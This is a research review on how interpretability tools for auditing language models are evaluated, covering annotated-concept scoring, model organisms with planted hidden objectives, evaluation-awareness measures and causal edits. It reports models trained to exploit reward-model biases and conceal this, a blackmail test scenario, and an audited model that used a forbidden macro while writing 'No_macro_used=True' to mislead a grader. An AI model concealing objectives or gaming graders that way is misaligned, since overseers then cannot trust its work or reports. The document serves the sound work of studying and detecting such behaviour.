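Researchers chose the 20 secret words in the Taboo game, so they could count how often an oracle found the right one. They can grade other open-ended methods in the same way, by checking whether a method finds the concepts that annotators marked in a dataset. But people use these methods to look for concepts that nobody marked, and finding one does not raise a method's score on such a test.

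### Grading against annotated concepts

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an autoencoder's features align with concepts that people understand. To measure this, a program picks a small group of features for each annotated concept and counts the group as active on an image if any of its features is active. The score is the F1 between the group's activity and the human labels, averaged over the concepts. The researchers then subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder, because a large dictionary of features will match some labels by chance.

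They also created pairs of images that differ in one annotated property, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so they recommend moderately sized dictionaries.

A high score is good evidence that a dictionary covers the annotated concepts, but it is no evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Suppose annotators have marked "chair" in 100 photographs, 10 of which show wheelchairs. One autoencoder has a single feature that is active on exactly those 100, so its F1 is 1. A second autoencoder has one feature for the 90 ordinary chairs and one for the 10 wheelchairs. Together, these two features also score 1, although the engineer would learn much more from them. If the method could match only one feature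 to each concept, the more informative autoencoder would score lower, at 2 × 1 × 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.95.

### Hiding a behaviour for investigators to find

Researchers can test without annotated concepts by training a model to have a secret behaviour and asking investigators to discover it. They call this a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Marks and colleagues (2025) built a well-known example with a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of it based on Claude Haiku 3.5 to test natural language autoencoders.

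This model was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. One is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To succeed, an investigator has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

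In the original exercise, teams of people identified the objective with several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier successes depended on access to the training data, where a search for "reward model" soon leads to the invented documents. In their own benchmark, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find the cause without any training data when it used a natural language autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help the agent.

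The researchers knew from earlier work where to look, which a real auditor would not. They read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where that work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalisers trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers used in their other evaluations, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have chosen the later layer and missed the cause.

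A test on one model also can't show whether a tool works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue, and it doesn't look inside that model.

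The benefit of tools that read or change activations depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. For one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on examples of the behaviour, they made almost no difference. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. Where this training was more robust, tools that had helped on easier models often reduced the agent's success.

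Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the success of activation oracles and three other techniques at finding the quirks varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's normal training data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise by accident. The models had only about a billion parameters, but the result suggests that many benchmarks are easier than real audits.

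Few researchers have checked for this problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism should stay as capable as the kind of model it stands in for, and reviews what earlier projects measured. According to that review, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the planted behaviour, but not whether its activations still looked natural.

### Changing conditions and predicting the result

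Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so researchers can't label that suspicion. They can still predict which changes should strengthen or weaken it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and said nothing about a test, but a description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

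Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such descriptions into a measure. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one, and flagged the transcript if any description indicated awareness of an evaluation. They then tested three predictions:

- **Evaluations should produce more flags than ordinary use.** Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the measure flagged 2, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never said that it suspected a test.
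- **Pushing the activations towards "this is a test" should produce more flags, and pushing them away should produce fewer.** The researchers calculated a direction from prompts that did or didn't tell the model it was undergoing testing. Adding or subtracting this direction had the predicted effect in all six evaluations they tried.
- **More realistic prompts should produce fewer flags.** After Claude had rewritten the prompts of 11 evaluations, the rate was equal or lower in every one, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

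The result of 2 in 50 is encouraging but imprecise, since it is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%. The rule is also sensitive to rare grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.999^50).

It is harder to tell whether the descriptions reflect the model's suspicion or only text that looks like an evaluation. Evaluations and the realistic prompts both differ from ordinary use in their wording, so a verbaliser that only summarised the text could pass both tests. Adding a direction leaves the prompt unchanged, but the researchers added it at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may have described the added direction. Agreement among the three tests makes the measure more credible, but each result could still have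 one of these simpler explanations.

The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model stated suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged, partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

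### Editing the explanation

If a description is right about what the model is planning, changing the plan in the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and the couplet about a carrot, whose second line normally ends in "rabbit". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's real activation h at the line break:

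Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h′ = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength of the change. One new line ended in "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The successful edits show that the edited text corresponds to something that can affect the rhyme. They are weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit", because the edit contains the word "mouse" and may simply have made the model more likely to say it. A failed edit may mean only that the layer was wrong. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier researchers had located the plan.

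Another experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When they edited the descriptions so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit did not mention any number the model could output, so the effect more likely came from a change in how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

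An effect found on one kind of input may not hold on another. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old, very small language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He found features that responded strongly to particular names. When he changed the names, the other words or the form of the sentence, these features affected the answer much less, even where they remained active. An engineer who has confirmed a cause on city streets would therefore have to repeat the intervention on country roads to check that it holds there.

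Editing can test only the concepts that the method has already named, as with erasing objects from photographs. If the verbaliser's description mentions a man and a chair but not a wheelchair, the engineer cannot test "wheelchair" by editing the description.

### Does the explanation add anything?

An auditor usually has the transcript, so an explanation of the activations adds nothing if she could have learned the same from the transcript alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two earlier verbalisation methods provide more information than the transcript. One inserts an activation into the prompt of an untrained copy of the model, and the other trains a copy to answer questions about activations.

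On a standard set of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the trained verbaliser for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time and the untrained one 38%. The same language model was also right 64% of the time when given the original text instead of activations. For Ministral 8B, the text-only version did best, at 68%, compared with 61% for the trained verbaliser and 27% for the untrained one. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser gets information from the activations that couldn't be worked out from the text.

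Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about invented people that the verbaliser had never seen. When the facts fitted common associations with the names, the trained verbaliser gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, so its earlier answers had mostly been guesses based on the names. With invented names and invented facts, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

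The verbaliser also made the reverse error. When it had facts about invented people that the target lacked, it reported them 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the type of fact. A faithful reading of the target would have included none of them. However, the newer activation oracles did recover some facts about fictional people.

Natural language autoencoders learn from reconstruction, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a useful description. Suppose the verbaliser writes "chair" for "wheelchair" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction is as accurate as before, but the text misleads anyone who reads it.

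He therefore tested what a reader can learn from the text. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short, true accounts of what happened and up to eight false rivals for each, which differed from it in one or two claims. A second language model, standing in for a human reader, then had to pick the true account. Since some false accounts look suspicious even to someone without evidence, Denamganaï also gave this reader the evidence from a different conversation and calculated

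gain = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A is the share of false accounts that the true one beats with the right evidence, and A₀ is the share with the wrong evidence. With the verbaliser's descriptions, A was 0.615 and A₀ was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437 ≈ 12%. For Gemma-3-12B, it was about 25%. With the transcript, the gain was between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which of several conversations an activation came from, which fits the earlier finding that they get themes right more often than details.

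The transcript was bound to do better in this comparison, because every claim can be checked against it and the procedure kept only false accounts that a judge with the transcript had rejected. A second experiment tests the verbaliser more fairly. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, and in others the model would have chosen that option anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate run without the hint.

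Using the activation just before the answer, a linear probe could partly distinguish the cases, with an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one of the two question sets. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%. An activation oracle and the logit lens did no better. The test covers only one token per question, and the verbaliser might have mentioned the hint at another token. Still, the probe shows that these activations contained useful information missing from the descriptions.

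### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours also come from a fixed list. Someone has to think of a behaviour, such as flattery, before a model can be trained to hide it, so the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* include only ones that people had already imagined. Success in detecting them is useful for open-ended auditing only if it carries over to behaviours that nobody intended.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, provide the most direct evidence, which is discouraging. They ran language models on prompts drawn mostly from real user conversations and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour. An agent edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function named `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the inputs to `a`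 and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

The researchers then had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. They always gave it the transcript, and in some runs they also gave it an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions about either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an agent spent a night optimising how the predictor used the tools. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

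The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases, so the predictor had to infer it from words that appeared near each other.

This is consistent with the successes on planted behaviours. A planted secret is stored in the model's weights and may never appear in a transcript, so a tool that reads activations can provide information the transcript lacks. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the causes were parts of the prompt, which the predictor could already see. The predictor also received the proposed cause as part of the question, so the test provides little evidence about whether a tool could have suggested that cause to someone who didn't know where to look. And the study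 tested only edits that an agent came up with, which leaves out causes the agent never considered.

Audits of real models before release provide some evidence on that point. The strongest case is the language switching in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, because descriptions of the model's activations led researchers to suspect a fault in the training data before they found it. In the same audit, testers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces the effects of individual features, supported this account.

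During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, researchers examined a task that prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. The follow-up experiment with odd and even numbers used Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting, so it is better evidence that a model can respond to a grader without saying so than that this account of Mythos Preview is correct.

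Anthropic's researchers chose these cases to illustrate their method, so the cases do not show how often descriptions misled an auditor. In each case, auditors also knew which transcript to examine because the output contained something odd. They would not know where to look if a behaviour seemed normal from outside, and describing every conversation would take too much compute.
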